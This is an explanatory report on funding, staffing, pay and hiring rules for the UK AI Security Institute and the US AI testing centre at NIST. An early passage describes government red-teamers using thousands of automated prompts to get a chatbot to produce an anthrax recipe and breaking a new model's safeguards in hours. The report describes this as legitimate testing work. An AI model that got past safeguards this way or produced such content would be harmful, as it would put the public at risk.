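# Funding government technical capacity for AI safety oversight

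## What is government technical capacity, and who pays for it?

Government technical capacity, in AI safety, means the staff, computing power, tools and model access that let a public body test AI systems and judge developers' claims for itself. A government without it can still pass AI laws and read companies' safety reports, but it cannot independently check whether those reports are right. The two best-known bodies that do this testing are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency. The centre has had three names since 2023 and appears below as "the US centre". Taxpayers fund both bodies. Private donors can add to the work in several ways, but how much good their money does is an open question.

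### What the staff do

They mostly test models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express, opens with four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused a plain request, so the testers used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Attacking a system to find its weak points before somebody hostile does is called red-teaming. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness.

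Red-teaming is slow and needs experts, so AISI combines it with other methods. In *Our First Year*, the institute's review of its work up to late 2024, Ilott and Leung describe automated benchmarks, which put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly, and "human uplift" studies, which resemble randomised trials. In these studies, novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with an AI system's help, and researchers measure whether the help made a difference. AISI tested 16 models in that first year. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

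Testing before release matters because the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Testing after release shows what the public has. For the national security tests, developers often give the US centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses all their requests, testers learn how well it refuses but little about what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

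AISI's testing is not a form of licensing. Ilott and Leung write that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses a model as safe. Some results stay secret because they would help an attacker.

The remaining work is writing testing software, advising the rest of government and helping to write standards. AISI wrote Inspect, open-source software that runs tests and lets other teams repeat them. Other governments and some of the leading developers use it. AISI notes that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. NIST reports that the US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluation of AI systems at the point of purchase. Congressman Jay Obernolte told a hearing that the centre's evaluations are essential to a "regulatory toolbox"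 for sectoral regulators, the agencies that each oversee one industry, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. NIST has long worked on standards. The centre helps to draft guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and it helps industry write voluntary standards.

### How the two institutes began

The British body started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, around the first AI Safety Summit, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, the first in the world. Within a year, ten comparable bodies belonged to an international network, and the British and American institutes had run several joint tests.

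In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*).

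The US AI Safety Institute was set up in November 2023, the same month as the British one. Its first agreements with developers were with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST said it planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies' models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's list of the centre's tasks, reproduced by SSTI, a US non-profit that follows science policy, still included voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. By November 2026 the centre had a third name, and its official NIST page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

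### Testing by agreement and testing by law

Neither body can make a company hand over a model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. None of the three had regulatory powers, according to a summary of the report by the law firm Burges Salmon. The British government said in 2024 that it would put its institute on a statutory footing. Two years later it announced another set of AI protections, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

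Voluntary agreement has worked better than might be expected. Companies have handed over unreleased models, and stripped-down versions of them, though no law required it. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

But an agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it to, and sometimes a third party influences whether it holds. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI released more models, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms not to share them with AISI until American authorities had tested them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models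 again. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The European Union chose to compel companies to cooperate. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act. Under Article 92 (European Commission edition), the office may evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses faces a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher;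 for Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those requests were for documents and did not involve testing a model.

A regulator can have the power to demand a model without being able to test it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit with this power had 36 people when the power took effect. Christoph thinks even fewer outsiders are qualified to help.

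A government needs only staff and computers to test an open-weight model. The developer has published the model's trained parameters, so the government can download them without the developer's agreement and without compelling access. The US centre has assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### Four routes for the money

Public budgets are the obvious way to pay for technical capacity. In October 2026, the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers, whose cost does not appear in its own budget. In the US, Congress must pass an appropriation, a law that provides money for a given year. An authorisation only permits a programme and suggests a sum. Obernolte's plan to write the US centre into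 law would make it harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate money for its staff.

Private money can also go inside government, as gifts or through staff placements. In a fellowship, an outside organisation pays all or part of the cost of a fixed-term placement. In a secondment, someone works temporarily for a public body but remains another organisation's employee. The American version is called an IPA assignment, after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In the US, it is unlawful for an agency to add outside money to its appropriation without legal authority, a practice called augmentation.

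A shared fund is a looser arrangement. AISI's Alignment Project makes grants for research on getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. According to AISI, by February 2026 the project's first round included 60 projects, and new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. The fund supports research that AISI wants done, but it does not add testers within government.

Donors who fund advocacy pay people to argue for a larger public budget, and if the advocates succeed, taxpayers pay for the staff. Advocates typically publish reports that recommend a specific figure. For example, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended that the EU's AI Office expand by 2030 to at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models.

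The donor can instead give to a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both government and the developers that tests AI systems or audits safety practices. The best-known example is METR, a US non-profit that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Such a grant needs no minister's approval. An evaluator has no more right to see an unreleased model than AISI has, although the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to test on its behalf.

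### Working out what a donation buys

Comparing these routes requires a few terms from economics. To explain them, suppose an institute has £10 million a year and 50 testers, and completes 100 evaluations.

On average, then, £1 million buys ten evaluations. Suppose that another £1 million would buy only five, because the easy ones are done and the senior staff are already stretched. Five evaluations is the marginal return, the good that the next pound does as opposed to the average pound. A donor should care about the five. (An evaluation that changes nobody's decision does no good at all, so even this is a stand-in for what the donor really wants.)

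Suppose the donor gives the £1 million, and the finance ministry responds by cutting its own contribution from £10 million to £9.4 million. The institute ends up with £10.4 million, so the gift has added £400,000 and bought two extra evaluations instead of five. This is crowding out, where private money causes government to spend less than it otherwise would.

Leverage is the value that a donor's money moves or creates, divided by what the donor spends. Suppose the donor had spent £200,000 on advocacy instead, and the ministry had added £2 million that it would not otherwise have spent. The leverage would be ten. If the campaign had only a one-in-five chance of securing that money, the expected leverage would be two. Most disagreement about leverage figures is over that probability, which nobody observes directly.

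Finally, suppose the ministry doubles the budget to £20 million, enough for 50 more testers. If the institute can recruit, vet and train only 15 people a year, 35 of the new posts will still be empty after a year. The institute's growth is limited by its absorptive capacity, the speed at which an organisation can turn new money into useful work.

### Which constraint binds?

Five constraints could limit government testing: money, pay rules, people, access and political will. A constraint is binding if easing it would let the institute do more, while easing the others would not. A funder has to identify the binding constraint before choosing a route, since money helps directly with only some of the five.

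If good applicants would accept the salaries the institute may lawfully pay, it needs money to hire them, and almost any source will do. If pay rules are the obstacle, a larger budget only funds more posts at a salary the best candidates have already turned down. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for senior technical roles at $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI and $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU's AI Office, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. A fellowship might get around such pay rules.

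There may be too few people who can do the work. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) assumes that access to technical talent is the bottleneck for AI safety, and tests whether consulting firms could supply more of it. If this assumption is true, a grant that lets METR hire someone away from AISI achieves very little, and training new people would help more than raising pay.

Access and political will are harder to buy. No salary offer would have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A law or an understanding with Washington might have, but a donor can influence either only through advocacy. The EU's AI Office has the legal power that AISI lacks but too few people to use it, so the same million pounds spent on testers would face a different obstacle in Brussels than in London.

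## How large are the UK and US institutes?

The UK's AISI has a planned budget of £60 million for the current financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The US centre has a smaller staff and a budget of $10 million or $11 million, depending on the source. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That ratio is roughly right, but nearly all the figures behind it are plans or limits rather than actual spending, and the two countries' figures cover different things.

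The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's former home, gave AISI £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year in its April 2025 research budget (DSIT, 2025). In October 2025, it set aside another £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total (DSIT, 2025). The further £120 million came from the finance ministry in 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

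The American money comes from a spending bill that Congress passed in January 2026 for the fiscal year from October 2025 to September 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the accompanying instructions, which allot "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million to the centre. Two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), put the centre slightly higher, at $11.0 million, in their June slides, *NIST Budget Update*.

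| Year | Body | Money | What the figure counts | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK taskforce that became AISI | – | – | 14 researchers |
| 2025/26 | AISI | £66m | Allocation in DSIT's R&D budget | Over 100 by the annual report of July 2026 |
| 2026/27 | AISI | £60m | Plan to maintain current operations | Over 100 in June 2026 |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | AISI | £60m a year | Same plan | – |
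| Years not stated | AISI | £120m | Addition in the October 2026 Budget | – |
| Fiscal 2026 | US centre | Up to $10m | Ceiling, within a floor of $55m for NIST's AI work | – |
| Fiscal 2026 | US centre | $11.0m | Starting point for NIST's next budget request | – |
| Fiscal 2027 | US centre | $28.0m | Request to Congress, not yet law | – |

### A British budget planned to stand still

DSIT's four-year plan cuts AISI's funding by about 9% in 2026/27 and then holds it at £60 million a year through 2029/30. If inflation is 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT said in a footnote that the money was meant "to maintain current operations".

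DSIT expected its overall R&D budget to grow in real terms. It planned to raise funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million over the same period. AISI's £240 million is about 0.4% of the £55.4 billion that DSIT itemised.

AISI's actual spending may differ from DSIT's figures, which DSIT asked readers to treat as a guide because it wanted the freedom to move money between years and out of programmes that underspend. Andy Burnham's new government has since decided to disband DSIT, as Computer Weekly reported in July 2026. The Cabinet Office, AISI's new home, presumably inherits the £60 million a year.

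The £240 million covers the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) annual budgets for the four years after its £66 million a year ended, but it appears in several sources and is easy to count twice. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists it within £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the £240 million that AISI "got" in 2025 next to an annual budget of about £66 million, as if it were a lump sum on top of that budget. In June 2026, AISI's website still advertised £66 million per financial year, although DSIT had planned £60 million for the financial year that had begun two months earlier.

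### The extra £120 million

The Treasury did not say which years the £120 million for AISI covers. The same announcement lists £23 million for an AI Economics Institute "over the next three years" and £10 million "per year" for studying AI's effect on jobs. The £120 million is probably a total for several years, since the Treasury marked the jobs money as annual but not the AISI money.

The effect of the extra money depends heavily on how long it is spread over. Over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would add £40 million a year and raise AISI's annual budget to £100 million, two-thirds more than planned. If the government also spends some of it in 2026/27, the budget would average £90 million a year over four years. Over two years, the money would double the annual budget to £120 million and then run out.

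The Budget's AISI funding seems to be new money. The Treasury calls it "additional", and *Budget Bytes* (2026), a commentary by the British technology industry's trade body, techUK, describes the Budget as providing "new money on AI security and cyber". techUK isn't neutral, since it had asked for more AISI funding and was pleased to get it, but it was willing to say that it thought the quantum technology funding in the same Budget was repackaged from existing funds.

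The rest of the security package goes to bodies other than AISI. techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The bodies that receive this money may well compete with AISI for the same few specialists.

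The New York Times report in The Indian Express gave a figure of £360 million in May 2026, describing it only as "government money". This can't be the sum of the £240 million and the £120 million, because the Treasury didn't announce the £120 million until five months later. The £66 million for 2025/26 and the £240 million after it add up to £306 million. The other £54 million might be spending from before April 2025, but that is a guess. The money announced for April 2025 to March 2030 now totals £426 million, if the government spends all of the £120 million within that period.

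### A ceiling inside a floor

Congress's spending bill requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and allows it to spend "up to" $10 million of that through the centre. NIST could therefore follow Congress's instructions by giving the centre $4 million and its other AI researchers $51 million. If it gave the centre the full $10 million but the others only $40 million, it would break those instructions, because the total would be $5 million short.

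So Congress guaranteed money for NIST's AI work as a whole but not for the centre. The figures are in a joint explanatory statement, in which the two chambers' negotiators describe how they want the money used. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies have to follow the statement's directions and cannot cut a programme listed in it without the approval of the appropriations committees. That protects the minimum for NIST's AI work quite well, but the centre's $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could spend $3 million on it without breaching the limit.

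The floor also matters because funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell by about $13 million in fiscal 2026, to $843.9 million, as Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* of March 2026 shows. NIST planned to protect its priorities, including emerging technologies, and to spread the cut over everything else. The agency's total funding rose from $1,157.0 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847.1 million in fiscal 2026, but $663.2 million of the 2026 total is for projects that members of Congress picked, such as construction at outside institutions.

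Gates, who directs NIST's budget office, and Szakal, its director for policy and planning, give the $11.0 million figure in a request to Congress to expand the centre "from $11.0 M to $28.0 M" in fiscal 2027. They don't explain why it exceeds the $10 million ceiling. The ceiling may apply only to the money that Congress provided "to expand on" NIST's AI efforts, so that NIST can add a little from its general laboratory funds. Or NIST may have adjusted the starting point for costs such as pay rises, as agencies often do when they prepare next year's request. Either would produce a gap of this size.

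The March slides suggest another reason for caution, because the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan for the fiscal year almost halfway through it. The $11.0 million from June is therefore the better guide to what NIST planned to spend, and the $10 million to what Congress intended, but neither figure shows what was actually spent.

### How many people work there?

The UK body has grown quickly. In the second half of 2023, a minister told Parliament that the taskforce had 14 researchers and wanted more, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. An undated description on the AI Security Institute (AISI) website gives "over 30 technical staff". DSIT (2026) wrote in the annual report for the year to March 2026 that AISI had "grown to over a 100".

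If AISI reached 100 technical staff by March 2026, it added about 35 a year on average, net of departures. This is one of the few pieces of hard evidence about how much growth it can absorb.

The total number of employees is less clear. The Indian Express reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, which could mean 101 or 140, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. Both can't be exactly right unless those other teams are tiny. Most likely, either the newspaper counted only technical staff or AISI defines "technical" broadly.

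The Associated Press calls the US centre "tiny" and mentions departures, while NIST's budget slides give its funding but not its headcount. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the centre could employ 44 of them by spending its entire $11.0 million on them and nothing on computing. If its total spending per technical employee matched AISI's, it could employ about 12. The number its own budget supports probably lies somewhere between, though other parts of NIST could lend it staff whom its budget does not cover.

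### Where the money goes

£66 million divided by 100 technical staff is £660,000 each, and the £60 million planned for 2026/27 is £600,000 each. AISI has "over" 100 technical staff, so the true figures are somewhat lower.

The £660,000 has to cover non-technical staff, contractors, computing that AISI buys, and grants to outside researchers as well as technical staff, so no one at AISI earns close to that amount from this budget.

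By a rough estimate, AISI spends at most a third of its budget on pay for technical staff. *Regulating AI Agents* put the top of AISI's base pay for senior technical roles at $175,000, or about £130,000. If all 100 technical staff earned that, and allowances, pensions and employer taxes added half as much again, the total would be about £20 million, or 30% of the 2025/26 budget. Most of the staff aren't senior, so the real share is probably lower.

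DSIT published AISI's budget as a single line, so there is no official breakdown of the remainder. The public figures for grants are totals for whole programmes rather than annual amounts. AISI says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. The UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025 for outside research on AI security. The Alignment Project's £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If AISI paid out its £15 million evenly over three years, grants would take £5 million a year, or about 8% of the budget.

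AISI also uses public supercomputers that its own budget doesn't cover. They are worth more than £1.5 billion, but many other researchers use them too, so AISI's share of that value is unknown.

The accounts may also leave out some of AISI's running costs, such as office space or a share of the department's lawyers and recruiters, because these could fall on other budgets. AISI's £66 million is in the R&D budget, which DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* treats as capital spending, separate from running costs such as staff and corporate services. DSIT does not specify which of AISI's costs it counts as R&D.

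It is difficult to say what the extra £120 million will buy. If AISI gets £100 million a year and keeps spending £600,000 per technical employee, it will need about 167 technical employees. Hiring the additional 67 would take roughly two years at the growth rate of the past few years. AISI could instead spend most of the increase on computing or grants, which would leave the number of testers about the same.

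### Is it really eight to one?

The Associated Press does not explain how it calculated the ratio, but the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reproduces it. The article converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's £60 million is worth $80.5 million, about eight times the American ceiling of $10 million. Using NIST's $11.0 million instead lowers the ratio to 7.3.

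The ratio between the two institutes' budgets could soon change considerably. At £100 million a year, AISI's budget would be about 12 times the US centre's $11.0 million. If Congress also approved the $28.0 million the administration wants for fiscal 2027, the ratio would fall to just under five.

A bigger problem is that AISI's budget pays for a whole institute, including its grants and basic research, while the US figure covers one centre inside an agency that does other AI research. The ratio falls to about 1.5 to one if AISI's $80.5 million is compared with the $55 million floor for all of NIST's AI work. But that comparison overstates US capacity to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, because much of NIST's AI research has little to do with such testing. A ratio closer to eight to one is a better guide for that work, although the US centre can also draw on NIST's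 expertise.

Output is not simply proportional to budget. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 models, while the US centre completed its 40-odd evaluations with an eighth of the budget. These figures don't show that the US centre is ten times as efficient, because some evaluations take far more work than others and one model can go through several.

### The budgets against the job

AISI's research covers seven areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, human control of AI systems, systems acting autonomously, AI's influence on people, and how society can withstand misuse. Some of these are whole academic fields. AISI also has to test new models before release and advise ministers. If it split 100 technical staff evenly between the seven areas, each would have about 14 people, as many researchers as the entire taskforce had in 2023.

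The US centre has a similarly long list of tasks. Gates and Szakal, who argue for the larger budget, want the centre to lead American testing of commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse China's most advanced models and their vulnerabilities, and assess the state of AI progress. It also works on standards and on the government's own purchases of AI. With somewhere between a dozen and forty people on its own budget, it would have only a few for each task, and losing two good specialists in one area could stop the work there.

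The companies whose models these bodies test can spend sums comparable to these budgets on a side project. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is about $7.5 million, or two-thirds of the US centre's annual budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The full amount would exceed three years of AISI's planned funding of £60 million a year, although the credits cost the companies less to provide than their face value.

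The US centre is so small that an extra $5 million a year would increase its budget by 45%, compared with about 6% for AISI. If the centre could hire at the assumed $250,000 a head, the money would pay for 20 more people.

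## Do pay limits and hiring rules keep experts out?

Under the ordinary rules, a scientist at the US centre can earn at most $197,200 a year in 2026. The top of AISI's researcher pay scale is £145,000, or about $194,000 at $1.34 to the pound. Leading AI companies pay well above both figures, so the two institutes almost certainly lose some senior people because of pay limits. It is harder to show that pay is their main recruiting problem. AISI has built a team of more than 100 technical staff on these salaries, and some rules, such as the residency requirement for security clearance, would keep candidates out regardless of funding.

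### How the US sets pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. The government adds a supplement based on the local labour market, which is 33.94% in the Washington area, where NIST has its headquarters. The law caps the total at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), puts Level IV at $197,200.

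The cap flattens pay at the top of the scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own equivalent of the General Schedule. In the Dallas area, an employee at step 7 of grade 15 earns $193,005, according to NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. Each step in that grade is worth about $5,360, which would bring step 10 to about $209,000, but the cap holds steps 8, 9 and 10 at $197,200.

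NIST has replaced the General Schedule's grades and steps with five broad pay bands, which give managers more room to reward a strong candidate. In NIST's 2026 pay chart, scientists and engineers in Band IV, equivalent to grades 13 and 14, earn $121,785 to $187,093 in the Washington area. Band V, equivalent to grade 15, runs from $169,279 to $197,200, and the ceiling for division chiefs is also $197,200. The bands let NIST raise someone's pay faster than the General Schedule would, but the maximum is the same.

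Critical position pay lets an agency exceed the usual pay limits for a post that needs exceptional expertise and is crucial to the agency's mission. The agency can pay up to Level I of the Executive Schedule, which is $253,100 in 2026. The Office of Personnel Management has to agree, and the law allows at most 800 such posts across the government. Pay above Level I needs the President's written approval.

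Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants when qualified people are scarce. This saves time but does not raise the salary. Agencies can use expert appointments to hire specialists for temporary or occasional work, normally at daily rates tied to the General Schedule. NIST has long had this option. Its web page *Pay and Compensation*, archived in 2008, lists "Experts and Consultants" as one of the agency's four pay systems.

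Senior executives can earn up to $228,000, or $209,600 if their agency lacks a certified appraisal system, according to *Executive & Senior Level Pay Tables*. Most senior executive jobs are in management, though, so an institute that promotes its best tester to raise her pay leaves her less time for testing.

Congress could loosen the rules without spending anything. MeriTalk reports that the Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties introduced in February 2026, would expand federal authority to hire technical AI experts. The US centre would still need an appropriation to pay them.

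### How the UK sets pay

British departments set pay for most of their own staff, within limits the government publishes each year. For 2026/27 they may raise average pay by up to 3.5% for grades below the Senior Civil Service, the top management tier, according to *Pay progression for Senior Civil Servants is welcome* (2026) by the FDA, a civil service union. Departments can pay many technical specialists more under a separate framework for digital, data and technology jobs. AISI's researchers are outside that framework too, on the grounds that their work needs deeper expertise in frontier AI.

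The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers and engineers that closed in September 2026, lists five levels of pay, from £65,000 to £145,000. At each level, AISI adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary, and staff can spend it like any other pay. The lowest level combines a base salary of £39,850 with an allowance of at least £25,150. At the highest level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605.

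AISI contributes 28.97% of a researcher's base salary to their pension and nothing on the allowance. At the top level this comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the same percentage applied to base salary and allowance together.

Ordinary civil service pay rises may not improve AISI's offers, because the allowance can fall as the base salary rises. A better offer requires someone to approve a higher total. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of an AISI advert from October 2025, lists a top salary of £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. By September 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. A new recruit at the top level would have gained about £1,700 a year in pension contributions and nothing in take-home pay.

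The government has evidently been willing, at least once, to pay for scarce technical skill regardless of rank. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000, with pension contributions on the full salary, for a scientist to run the institute's research. Its *Director AISI* advert, from the same month, offered £100,000 to £162,500 for someone to run policy, national security and operations. The adverts describe the two as equal co-leaders.

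More exceptions may follow. The FDA reports that the government has made it simpler for departments to request extra pay to recruit or keep specialists.

### What competitors pay

*Regulating AI Agents* compared base pay, converted to US dollars, at two public bodies, at METR, and at the European offices of leading AI companies.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy roles | Legal roles |
|---|---|---|---|
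| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| AISI | $126,000–175,000 | $49,000–74,000 | $58,000–101,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | – | – |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000 | $199,000–290,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

Some technical roles at the companies pay more than $724,000. AISI pays more than the EU only for technical staff. Its lawyers and policy advisers earn about the same as their EU counterparts or somewhat less.

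The figures vary in reliability. The EU figures come from official salary grades, and the AISI figures come from published pay bands and adverts. *Regulating AI Agents* takes its company figures from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. The AISI range also looks a little low now, since the top three levels in the September advert pay £105,000 to £145,000, or about $141,000 to $194,000.

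Most of what base pay leaves out favours the companies. The largest omission is probably shares, which at a fast-growing AI company may be worth as much as a new employee's salary or more. AISI and the EU have no shares to give. Neither does METR, as a non-profit, so it is further behind the companies than the table suggests. The table also omits the companies' American offices, which compete with the US centre and generally pay more than those in London or Dublin.

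The pay comparison leaves out two benefits of government jobs, though neither comes close to closing the gap. AISI makes a generous pension contribution, but only on part of the salary. EU officials pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, so their take-home pay is higher than one would expect from the gross figure.

AISI pays well by the standards of British public research. In August 2026, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in its defence and national security programme at £45,505 to £51,241. The institute's senior research associates could earn up to £58,482, about £6,500 less than the pay at AISI's lowest level.

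### Rules that a bigger salary would not change

Candidates who accept the salary still have to get through the hiring process. British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, which takes time to run. AISI asked for help with this in 2024, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The Commission reports that the people AISI wanted were used to starting work a week after applying. That sounds quick even for a start-up, and the Commission gives no data to support it, but the complaint that hiring is too slow is plausible, because a researcher with a company's offer in hand is unlikely to wait months for a government to decide.

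The law allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. It gave AISI "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for certain types of role without the Commission considering each person separately. AISI had to follow agreed conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. It reported back regularly, and the Commission then raised the number of exceptions AISI could make. Other organisations now use the same approach.

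This reform cost very little and needed no new law. It has limits, because people hired through exceptions generally join for a fixed period and AISI still has to choose among candidates. According to the red-team advert, selection can involve up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders.

Money can speed up the parts of hiring that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) controls. AISI's spring 2026 advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* describes a team that seeks out researchers who "would not normally be available to government". A larger budget would pay for more recruiters and interviewers, but it would do much less about the "Treasury processes and central HR frameworks" that the successful candidate would have to handle, according to the same advert.

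#### Clearance and nationality

Security clearance is a stricter barrier, because higher pay can't shorten the period of UK residency it usually requires. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residency. Developed Vetting, the highest level it lists, usually requires ten. A foreign biologist who moves to London at 30 might therefore be 40 before she qualifies for the most sensitive work.

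Vetting rules restrict some jobs more than others. The red-team advert requires only basic checks, with a strong preference for people who could pass the lowest level of national security vetting. But an AISI advert copied by IT Jobs Watch limited a chemical and biological research post to people who could meet the criteria for Developed Vetting, which it described as "largely restricted to UK nationals". Few people understand both frontier AI and biological weapons, and this rule excludes most of those who are not British.

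AISI can otherwise hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is American. According to its advert, the Chief Research Officer job was also open to foreign candidates through an alternative route, which could delay their start.

The US is less open to hiring foreign experts. A 1976 executive order reserves most competitive civil service jobs for American citizens and nationals, with narrow exceptions. This is a serious restriction because the field employs so many immigrants, and more funding would not lift it.

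#### Headcount and probation

An institute that has reached its headcount ceiling can spend new money on computing, contractors or grants, but it can't add employees. The Commission's allowance for exceptions put a similar limit on AISI's fast hiring route. Until the Commission raised the allowance, AISI could not have used extra salary money to make more appointments that way.

The EU's AI Office struggled to fill the posts it had. In late 2025 it had 125 staff against a goal of 140. *Regulating AI Agents* cites reporting that slow recruitment, administrative requirements and pressure to balance staff between member states had made jobs, including senior ones, harder to fill. Approving another 50 posts would not have solved these problems.

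AISI had about 250 staff in total according to the spring 2026 advert for a deputy director, but about 200 according to the June advert for a director. The adverts probably counted different groups of people. Both figures are well above the number of technical staff, so a cap on total headcount would force AISI to choose between researchers and the people who support them.

New US federal employees usually serve one or two years of probation, during which their agency can dismiss them relatively easily. Under an April 2025 executive order, their appointments also end unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. A researcher with a secure, better-paid job has reason to worry about this risk, particularly after the mass dismissals of probationary staff earlier that year.

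#### Shares and past employers

The best-qualified candidates have often worked for an AI company and still own part of it. A US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver or fall under an exemption. British civil servants must declare relevant interests and may have to sell them.

An engineer might leave an AI company for the US centre while holding $2 million of the company's shares. She could keep them and avoid any test that might affect the company, but the centre may have wanted her for her knowledge of that company's models. She could instead sell, if the shares are tradable or the company lets her find a buyer, and give up any later gains. A higher salary might persuade her to sell, but it would not entitle her to keep the shares and work on tests that might affect the company.

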